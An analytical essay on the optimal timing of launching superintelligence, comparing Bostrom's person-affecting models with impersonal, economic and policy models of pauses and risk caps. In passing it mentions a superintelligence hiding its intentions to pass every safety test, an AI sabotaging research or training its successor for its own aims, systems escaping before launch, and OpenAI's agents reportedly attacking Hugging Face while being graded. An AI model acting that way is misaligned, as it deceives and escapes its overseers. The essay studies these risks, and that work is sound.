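Raising the assumed life expectancy above Bostrom's 1,400 years hardly changes how long people should wait, but lowering it matters more. If AI only halved the death rate, giving people 80 years instead of 40, they should wait about six years longer than under Bostrom's assumption. The difference is much larger when progress is slow. At 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best if people could then expect to live 1,400 years, but they should wait 74 years if they could expect only 60. The case for an early launch at high risk therefore depends on radical life extension, and curing a few major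 diseases would not be enough.

The benefits might also go to only some people. Suppose that after a successful launch half the population had 1,400 years left to live and the rest still had 40, perhaps because the treatments were expensive. The average would be 720 years, so launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 94 per cent. But half the population would face that risk and gain nothing.

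In Bostrom's timing model, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. Yet he cites the time needed for extensive clinical trials and worldwide distribution of new medicines as a reason to doubt that AI systems just short of AGI would quickly lower the death rate. Superintelligence might do the research much faster, but doctors would probably still want to watch patients for years before giving everyone a treatment meant to last for centuries.

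Adding a ten-year lag between the launch and the treatments lengthens the best wait by only about a month, because the lag follows the launch whenever it happens. But the lag does change who benefits. If the treatments take ten years, no launch can save someone with a year to live, even though she seems to need an early one most. It could only shorten the year she has. The people who would die because of a year's delay are those whom the treatments would otherwise have reached just in time. A lag would also make delay less harmful if doctors could use the waiting time to run some of the trials with help from existing AI systems.

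### If medicine improves anyway

How much people lose by waiting also depends on how fast they would die without transformative AI. Bostrom considers a breakthrough against ageing, which might come from weaker AI or ordinary research. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching transformative AI. Over those 50 years, people would face about the same risk of death as they now face over nine and a half.

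In the basic timing model, suppose better medicine cuts the overall death rate by 90 per cent after five years. If the risk from launching starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait about 32 years, until the risk is 1.7 per cent. About 18 per cent of people alive today would die during that wait. Without the medical improvement, people should wait only 9.4 years, but 21 per cent would die in that time.

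Bostrom's main results assume that the death rate stays constant until the launch. A commenter complained that he models safety progress in elaborate detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is, although by his own account it could postpone the best launch date considerably. Bostrom replied that technical progress on longevity has been slow so far and that it would be hard for expensive treatments to have a global effect quickly, but he gave no numerical estimate. The omission matters most for waits of decades, because medicine has more time to improve.

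Other readers asked why Bostrom had ignored cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, someone who died during a delay might still benefit from the launch. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing techniques preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. If future doctors could revive half of those who died waiting, the best wait in the 9.4-year case would be about 15 years.

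The death rate could also rise. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes between rival states enough to cause a major war. If the model's death rate doubled, the same people should wait only 4.3 years. He thinks a sudden change around the time AGI becomes possible is more likely to be for the worse. This is a reason to keep a pause at that stage short, provided that launching AGI would remove those dangers and that pausing would prolong the causes of the extra deaths.

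### Barnett's charge of harm

On LessWrong, Barnett welcomed Bostrom's paper and drew a stronger conclusion from it. He argued that by delaying medical progress, a pause would probably do "grave harm to billions of currently living people", including the forum's readers and their parents. He thinks the community avoids giving this harm serious weight because acknowledging it is uncomfortable.

Another commenter objected to the word "harm", arguing that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not harmed the patients who die without it, even though their deaths are terrible. Barnett answered that choosing not to help is different from preventing others from helping. Someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint to stop her from operating harms the patient, and he thinks a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine does something similar.

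Barnett's comparison counts against a legal ban, but not against a voluntary slowdown by a company, which is what Amodei proposes for Anthropic. It also leaves out the danger to other people. A surgeon endangers only her patient, who has usually agreed to the operation, while a company that launches transformative AI endangers billions of people who haven't agreed to it. If stopping the launch by force harms the people AI would have cured, then going ahead harms anyone the AI kills, and we can't decide which harm is larger by calling one of them a risk.

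Barnett accepts that his case depends largely on the risk being low. Suppose launch risk is 1 per cent and a year of safety work would cut it by a tenth. A year's delay would then save an expected 8 million lives but could lose up to 62 million, so he would be right to oppose it. If launch risk were 20 per cent, the same one-tenth cut would save an expected 160 million lives, and the early launch, rather than the delay, would do grave harm to people now living.

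### What people want besides a longer life

Jan Kulveit argued in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper measures too little of what people care about. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Real surgery patients decide according to their own preferences, but in the paper's surgery analogy a planner seems to choose the date by adding up years of life. Kulveit also expected people to quote the analogy as a general argument for acceleration, without the assumptions it depends on.

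Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex ethical view, and thinks it worth finding out what that part implies. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. On the surgery comparison, he said that working out the trade-offs can inform the patient's choice without taking it away from her. He conceded that people might well misuse the paper as Kulveit feared.

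Bostrom's answer about parents and children is reasonable, but the two concerns need not cancel out. A parent may prefer to die of old age and have her children outlive her, rather than take a gamble in which the whole family survives or dies together. The model cannot represent that preference, because it treats the deaths as interchangeable. His answer about the patient is less convincing. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping others from having it, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

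Other commenters objected that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in servitude with no prospect of escape. The basic model treats a failed launch only as death. If failure were instead as bad, on average, as success would be good, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 per cent to just under 49, and the 9.4-year wait would grow to 16 years. The model could also overstate the harm of failure. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

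Bostrom's focus on people alive today surprised people who knew his earlier work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it single-minded and very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Barnett's essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the opposing case, that extinction matters far more than other losses, to Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste*.

In the most hostile criticism on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka compared the paper's moral standpoint to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid death. He also argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the paper's title states its restriction to existing people, and that governments generally put much more weight on their present citizens than on people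 who might live in the distant future.

The comparison with killing is unfair, because the model counts the death of every living person as a loss. But Habryka's point about earlier generations is strong. If people in 1800 could have launched something with the same odds and the same potential benefit, the model's recommendation would have been the same. A failure would have prevented everyone born since from existing, and the model would not have counted that as a loss.

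## How future people and attitudes to risk change the answer

On the impersonal view, people who would never exist if a launch went wrong also count. If a launch killed everyone, the loss would include every life that might have followed, as well as the 8 billion people alive today, so a much longer wait to avoid that is worthwhile.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could support about 10¹⁰ people around each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. On that assumption, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹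 lives a second.

Although this looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying, Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades removes a tiny share of what the future could contain, while extinction removes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". This holds if the resources stay usable for at least a billion years, because 1 per cent of a billion is ten million. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. To be worthwhile for people alive today, it has to lower the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point, eight million times as much.

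Bostrom's argument assumes that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. He thought some discounting of the future would not change the conclusion, but a rate of 3 per cent a year, which economists often use, would change it completely. At that rate, cutting the risk from 20 to 19 per cent justifies a delay of only five months.

Bostrom's figure also depends on humanity having a long future. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, introduces the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year for ever, it could expect to last another thousand years, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten years of its existence instead of ten million. Bostrom's figure therefore assumes that humanity eventually becomes safe.

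His exchange rate also applies to existential risk as a whole, and launch risk is only part of that. While developers make a launch safer, humanity remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. If these carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, cutting launch risk from 20 to 19 per cent justifies a delay of about 12 years.

### If only survival matters

Dangers like nuclear war are state risks, which build up with the time humanity spends in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from moving to a new level of capability, however quickly or slowly, and launch risk is a risk of this kind. Bostrom summarises a minimalist model by Binder (2021) that trades state risk against the risk of launching superintelligence. Let b be the yearly extinction risk from other sources, while p and r stand, as before, for launch risk and its rate of decline. If the launch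 takes place after t years, humanity comes through with probability

e^(−bt) × (1 − p).

An extra year of waiting improves the odds of a good launch by rp, but humanity has a chance b of going extinct in that year and losing the 1 − p it could have expected. The two balance when

p/(1 − p) = b/r.

People should wait to launch until launch risk has fallen to that level. The rule assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers and that all surviving futures are equally good. It gives no weight to anyone who dies while waiting.

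Suppose launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, so that r is 0.105, and b is 0.1 per cent. Humanity should then wait 29 years, until launch risk has fallen to 0.94 per cent. Waiting raises its chance of survival from 80 to 96 per cent. With the same launch risk and safety progress, the timing formula for people alive now gives a wait of about eight months. Those people would have reason to object to waiting 29 years, because at today's rate about 1.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes in that time, more than the 1.6 billion expected deaths from launching at once.

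The wait shrinks as the other dangers grow.

| Yearly extinction risk from other sources | The same risk over a century | Launch risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.5% | 39% | 4.5% | 14 years |
| 1% | 63% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 2% | 86% | 16% | 2 years |

Launching at once, at a risk of 20 per cent, is best only if b is above 2.6 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 93 per cent chance of destroying itself within a century without transformative AI.

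The two views differ most when safety progress is slow. In the next table, the starting risk is still 20 per cent and b is still 0.1 per cent.

| Safety progress per year | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait if only survival matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 5% | None | 46 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

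Expecting safety research to progress slowly gives people alive now a reason to hurry, but it gives humanity as a whole a reason to be patient, unless progress is slower than about 0.4 per cent a year. MIRI's position makes better sense from the point of view of humanity as a whole. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait under Binder's rule is 234 years, with a launch at a risk of 9 per cent, compared with 31 years and 69 per cent for people alive now. MIRI might still reject a 9 per cent risk, but it does expect the work to take generations. It is unclear whether research could keep reducing the risk at a steady rate for two centuries with no new systems to study.

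### Is standing still safe?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use state risk to argue for faster technological development in general. If each level of technology has its own dangers, a civilisation that advances faster spends less time at each level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that present technology carries a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction each year until humanity reaches a level of technology that ends this danger. The total risk is 18 per cent if that takes 40 years and 9.5 per cent if it takes 20. Suppose also that the move to the new level carries a one-off extinction risk, or step risk, of 5 per cent. Humanity then has a 78 per cent chance of surviving if it takes 40 years. Taking 20 years gives a better chance as long as the faster pace doesn't raise the step risk above 14 per cent.

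Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In that case, faster growth brings the safer period sooner. A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

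This is a good argument against assuming that a world without new technology would be safe, but a weaker one against delaying AI. The 2024 version's claim is about acceleration that is neutral between sectors, so protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Speeding up AI alone could bring forward the most dangerous step but not the research that would make it safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds to the danger, and a hurried launch could add to it.

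A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, also suggested that if risk is low today but growth would push it to a very high peak, stagnation might be better than growth, even though the risk would fall afterwards. The commenter would rather lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety at the same rate of growth. In Binder's terms, that means raising r without increasing b.

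### More money or more years

People who agree about the odds may still disagree about how much a good launch is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should keep using a hypothetical AI that, each year it runs, makes everyone 10 per cent richer but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year gains g and loses δ × v, so society should stop when

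v = g/δ.

The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v starts at about 6. Here g/δ is 10, and the AI is worth running at first. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises at a rate that depends on their relative risk aversion.

If relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times as rich, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If it is 2, so that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, society should stop after four and a half years, when v reaches 10 and the total risk is 4 per cent. If it is 3, society should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 per cent. The answer also depends heavily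 on the danger. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, g/δ is only 5, and society should not run it in any of these cases.

Jones's other model is closer to a launch, because society takes the whole risk at once. A successful AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, or makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. It may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

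| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth | Infinite wealth | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once risk aversion reaches 2, even infinite wealth adds little, because there is an upper limit to how good a year of life can be, and an average American in Jones's model already has six-sevenths of it. This limit doesn't apply to the gain from living longer, since someone with twice as many years can enjoy each of them as much as before. For people who are at least moderately risk-averse about money, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth, as it does in Bostrom's calculations.

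Jones also finds that caring more about the distant future can make people either more cautious or much bolder. With infinite wealth and a risk aversion of 2, lowering the discount rate almost as far as the model allows reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not affect mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones's planner must use the AI now or never, which explains the apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste*. If she could wait for a safer version, caring about later generations would be a strong reason to do so, since a few decades' delay would take away very little of their future.

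Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk as far as it can. He adds that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he added a correction saying that an error in his code had affected the results on pauses, and that some pauses were worthwhile when he used new code.

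*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares a wider set of futures. In the best one, AI takes over the important decisions, shares humanity's aims and runs a fully automated economy that could grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. In the others, its aims conflict with ours, and it may kill everyone immediately or much later, perhaps after it acquires a new capability. Growiec and Prettner expect the takeover to be irreversible, which would make a delayed catastrophe especially hard to avoid.

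Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If she could not remove the risk entirely, she might prefer to give up transformative AI. The gains can outweigh the danger only if there is no limit to how good life can become, and even then she would pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. However, they mainly ask how much risk to accept in exchange for faster growth, and Jones's figures suggest that the answer could be very different if AI also greatly lengthened life.

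Each extra year of life might be worth less than the one before, as with extra dollars. Jones's model does not allow for this, but Bostrom's does. He values x quality-adjusted, discounted years of life at x^(1 − γ), where a higher γ means that further years lose value faster. His main figure for γ, taken from studies in health economics, is 0.26. Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good as now, the discount rate is 3 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year. By his formulas, raising γ from 0 to 0.26 lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and from nothing to about a year if it starts at 20 per cent.

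These changes are modest, but 0.26 is also a modest amount of risk aversion. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would refuse that bet at even odds but accept it if her chance of winning were above 60 per cent. Many people would presumably still refuse it with a 40 per cent chance of immediate death. The studies are also weak evidence of how people would value a life of 1,400 years, which nobody has experienced. If such a life were worth only twice as much to someone as the 40 years she expects now, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 to 50 per cent.

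### Priority to the worse off

Using a single figure for curvature or life expectancy ignores large differences between people. Bostrom thinks that the poor and the miserable, like the old and the sick, should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In Jones's first model, poorer people should also accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should be willing to start the AI if the yearly risk of extinction is below 4 per cent, while for someone who consumes twice the average the limit is 0.8 per cent.

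Many moral philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom infers that this view favours launching earlier than the average person's interests would suggest. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the fact that their populations are younger.

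The argument also depends on whether old people count as worse off than young ones. They do if we count the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He thinks it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. By that measure, older people in rich countries are usually worse off, because the young can expect medicine to improve over many decades.

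Bostrom's argument compares what people can expect if there is no launch. The ranking changes if we compare how their lives actually turn out. Most people who die during a delay have lived several times as long as a ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch. Someone who gives priority to the shortest lives should worry most about that child, and may want a later launch than the argument suggests.

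Another possible view is that about 70 years make a full life. Dying at 30 is then a tragedy, but a person of 80 gains little from living to 500. On this "full cup" view, a launch would bring much less benefit but could still deprive the young of the years they need for a full life, so the best launch date would be considerably later.

Bostrom answers that the view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now tend to accompany it. If medicine restored an 80-year-old and her friends to youthful health, she would have as much reason to go on living as anyone else. Even now, old people value their remaining time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

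The reply is convincing about healthy old people, who should not count for less just because they have already lived 70 years. But it does not show that living from age 1,200 to 1,300 would matter as much as a child's chance to grow up. Someone could reject the idea of a full cup and still think the first 70 years deserve the most protection.

### What people would agree to

People's wishes may not match any of these measures. Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and expects most would find the question absurd. He himself cares about future generations, and objects that when Bostrom accounts for concern for others, he includes only people alive today.

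It is hard to say how much most people care about humanity's survival, but even moderate concern would make a difference. We can model someone who wants both a long life and humanity's survival by adding Bostrom's basic timing model to Binder's. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, progress of 10 per cent and b at 0.1 per cent, the best wait is as follows:

| Value she puts on humanity's survival, compared with a 1,400-year life of her own | Best wait |
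|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| A tenth as much | 1.4 years |
| As much | 6.6 years |
| Ten times as much | 21 years |

Someone who would give up her own extra centuries of life to prevent human extinction would want a delay of several years, even if she does not care about trillions of people in other galaxies.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work and states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Haggstrom regards this as a way of avoiding responsibility. He says that when critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that they merely follow from the view he chose to examine. Haggstrom thinks a philosopher should answer for his choice of what to publish now and what to leave for later, particularly if a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the rest.

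The complaint is too strong if it objects to working out what one moral view implies, since Bostrom did the same for the impersonal view in 2003. Even then he argued that people who held a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, so the later paper is less of a reversal than it seems. But the complaint is partly justified when applied to the paper's conclusion, where Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down before deploying it. His models give a reader who cares about future generations no reason to accept that advice.

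Haggstrom also thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A majority vote might well lead to a later launch date than Bostrom's averages, because half the world's people are under about 31 and most of them have time to wait. It would still allow a majority to risk the lives of everyone who voted against the launch. A long ban raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it would bind dying people who would gladly take the risk.

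## Where in development a pause teaches most

Bostrom and Binder assume in their timing rules that safety research lowers launch risk by the same proportion every year. But researchers may learn far more in a year at one stage of development than at another. If so, the value of a pause depends on when it begins as well as how long it lasts.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

In what he calls a multiphase model, Bostrom drops the assumption of steady progress. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they launch it. During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not yet know which algorithms and architectures AGI will use, which limits what they can check. Bostrom expects moderate progress in this phase.

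Once the system exists, researchers can run it in a confined environment, look for ways it fails while they slowly raise its capabilities, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall" that fades because people solve the easiest problems first. He assumes safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then roughly at the Phase 1 rate for several years. After that, he assumes it is very slow, since only fundamental research and new kinds of architecture are left.

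A burst like this greatly changes the best launch date. Suppose launch risk falls at 90 per cent a year for the first three months after the system exists, 50 per cent a year for the next twelve months, 10 per cent a year for the following five years, and 1 per cent a year after that. These rates are invented. The table applies Bostrom's basic timing formula, which counts only the lives of people alive today, to each stage.

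| Launch risk when the system first exists | Best wait with steady progress of 10% a year | Best pause with the burst | Risk at launch with the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 1% |
| 5% | None | 3 months | 2.8% |
| 20% | 8 months | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 3 years | 19% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.7 years | 19% |

The burst makes the best pause longer if the risk starts at 20 per cent, because each month of it removes so much danger, but much shorter if the risk starts at 50 per cent or more, because it removes most of the danger in little over a year. When progress slows to 10 per cent a year, launching is best, by the formula, at any risk below 19 per cent. Bostrom's own calculations also include discounting, risk aversion and a better life after the launch. Across eight scenarios, he finds that the best pause often lasts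 months or a few years.

The burst can also be a reason to hurry through Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away at the normal pace, and launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk. If developers could have the system at once, they should pause for 15 months and launch at a risk of 14 per cent. At the normal pace, with 10 per cent progress a year in Phase 1, they would launch after six and a quarter years at a risk of 8 per cent. The later launch would be safer, but 14 of every 100 people alive today would die before it, compared with 3 on the fast route. Each person's chance of reaching the long life is 83 per cent on the fast route and 78 per cent on the slow one.

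Bostrom gets similar results when he lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. In many of his cases, the best launch date is earlier than the default date, even with a pause included. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks that in practice technical difficulty and competition largely determine the length of Phase 1, while company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause.

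The advice to hurry depends heavily on whose interests count, and also on the starting risk. If that risk is 95 per cent instead of the example's 50, the two routes are about equally good for people alive today. If only humanity's survival matters, and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, developers should also use the five slower years that follow the burst. Humanity then has a 94 per cent chance of surviving at the normal pace and 91 per cent on the fast route, which gives up five years of Phase 1 research. People who disagree about how fast to approach AGI can therefore still agree to pause once it exists.

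A more serious problem is that the multiphase model leaves out any danger from the new system before its launch. Someone might steal the system while researchers study it, or it might escape. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still grading their performance. If the most dangerous period comes before launch, a pause at the end of development would start too late.

### Launching on evidence instead of on a date

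Bostrom's multiphase model assumes that everyone knows the launch risk and how fast it is falling. In his testing model, the decision-maker has to test the system to find out how dangerous it is. When AGI first exists, she thinks its launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, so her average estimate is 50 per cent. Safety work then lowers the risk on the same schedule as in the multiphase model, whatever the starting level. Each time the work has cut the risk by another 20 per cent, she runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

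One such test provides some information, but not much. By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered her average estimate from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers it further to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64. After three rounds of safety work without tests, her estimate would be 26 per cent. With a test in each round, it would be 8.5 per cent after three passes and 47 after three failures.

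Suppose no more tests follow and progress slows to 10 per cent a year. By the basic timing formula, she should launch immediately if the system has passed three tests, wait three years if she has run none, and wait almost nine years if it has failed three. A launch date fixed in advance would be far too late if the system kept passing or far too early if it kept failing. She does better with a policy that specifies what to do after each possible run of results.

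In Bostrom's version, the tests continue, so the decision-maker also has to consider what the next one might reveal. At each point, she compares launching now with waiting for more safety work and perhaps another test result. Bostrom calculates the best policy numerically by working backwards from the end. It usually leads to a launch within a year or two of AGI's arrival, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The percentage gain in expected value looks small, which he attributes largely to the assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

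Because safety progress triggers the tests, they come quickly at first and then become rare. At the invented rates, they would be about five weeks apart during the first three months, four months apart during the next year, and two years apart once progress had slowed to 10 per cent a year. A pause is therefore most valuable just after the system exists. But this schedule is an assumption of the model, and real tests might improve on a different one.

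Another assumption, that the tests are independent, may make them look better than they are. It gives a system that starts at a 95 per cent risk only a one in twenty chance of passing three tests. Real tests may all miss the same dangers, and a superintelligence that hid its intentions, as MIRI expects, would pass every time. If systems in the three most dangerous classes always passed, three passes would leave her estimate at 27 per cent, slightly higher than if she had never tested. Before using test results to decide on a launch, a developer would need some reason to think that the most dangerous systems could fail them.

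### The AI Futures Project's four options

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four ways to begin in the United States.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier systems, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project regards this pause as a stopgap.

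A government could instead set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave little for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from work done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its systems would then have to share the improvements with its competitors. The project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent and raising it once the arrangement works.

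Another option limits which AI systems companies may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when each generation was speeding up work on the next. It would also postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims. The project recommends choosing either this limit or the minimum shares, but not both.

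The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on risk would be best if regulators could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government might require that risk to stay below a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project acknowledges that this is high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

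A cap on risk is closest to the policy in Bostrom's testing model, because it lets a company with strong evidence of safety continue. It would also give a company that catches its system misbehaving a reason to withdraw it, which a slowdown alone would not. But the assessors' estimates would be subjective, companies would press the assessors to find little danger, and a government could misuse the cap to punish a company it disliked. Minimum compute shares are easier to measure and would apply equally to everyone.

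The AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom that it is better to slow down later in development. It objects to fixed compute shares because they add most of the extra time while systems are still fairly weak. It would rather slow development near the end, when going too fast is more dangerous and when more capable AI systems could help with safety research.

To illustrate the cap, the project supposes that at full speed, 18 months would pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every mental task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75 per cent without regulation and about 40 per cent with the cap. These figures are only an example, and the project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would progress and how hard alignment is.

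### Gan's case for pausing early

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a scenario from the same figures and usually finds an early pause better. His model covers the 18 months of rapid progress, and catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control, can happen at any time during them. The danger includes both the state risk of running the current system and the step risk of each advance to a stronger one. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

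monthly hazard = (state risk + step risk) × e^(−S).

The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred already. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Safety productivity is how much protection a given amount of safety research produces. In the scenario, a laboratory normally spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety, 50 per cent on improving capabilities and the rest on serving customers. At 5 per cent, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

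Gan values a month of pause at

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start of the period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause saves 0.117 of hazard. If the laboratory also moves the compute it was using for capability research into safety, it learns about twice as fast and saves 0.255. That takes eleven times as much safety compute, because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns.

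A month's pause becomes less valuable as development continues, because the current system becomes more dangerous to run and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. At the usual level of safety research, the value turns negative just before month 16. By then, pausing carries a hazard of about 8 per cent a month, about 35 times the initial level. With the extra compute, the value stays positive for a few weeks longer.

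In the next table, the laboratory pauses for 12 months, puts its capability compute into safety, and then follows its original schedule a year late. Gan published the 15 per cent result for constant productivity, and the other figures are new calculations from his formulas. In the last column, research becomes twenty times as productive by the end of the period, while the hazards at full speed stay the same.

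| Month in which the pause starts | Catastrophe risk, constant productivity | Catastrophe risk, productivity rises twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 6 | 19% | 12% |
| 12 | 31% | 18% |
| 15 | 50% | 33% |
| 17 | 81% | 56% |

When development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. An early pause gives researchers time to prepare for those months while the system they have is still fairly safe. If productivity is constant, a pause that starts in month 17 is worse than none, because it keeps a very dangerous system running for another year.

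Gan finds that pausing later is meaningfully better than pausing early only if stronger systems make research more productive and early knowledge fades. If productivity triples but all knowledge lasts, pausing at once is still best. If productivity stays constant and half of the knowledge is lost by the end, the best time to start is month 2, but this is barely better than pausing at once. If both happen, the best time is about month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30. If the period is also extended to 36 months, waiting lowers the risk by about six percentage points.

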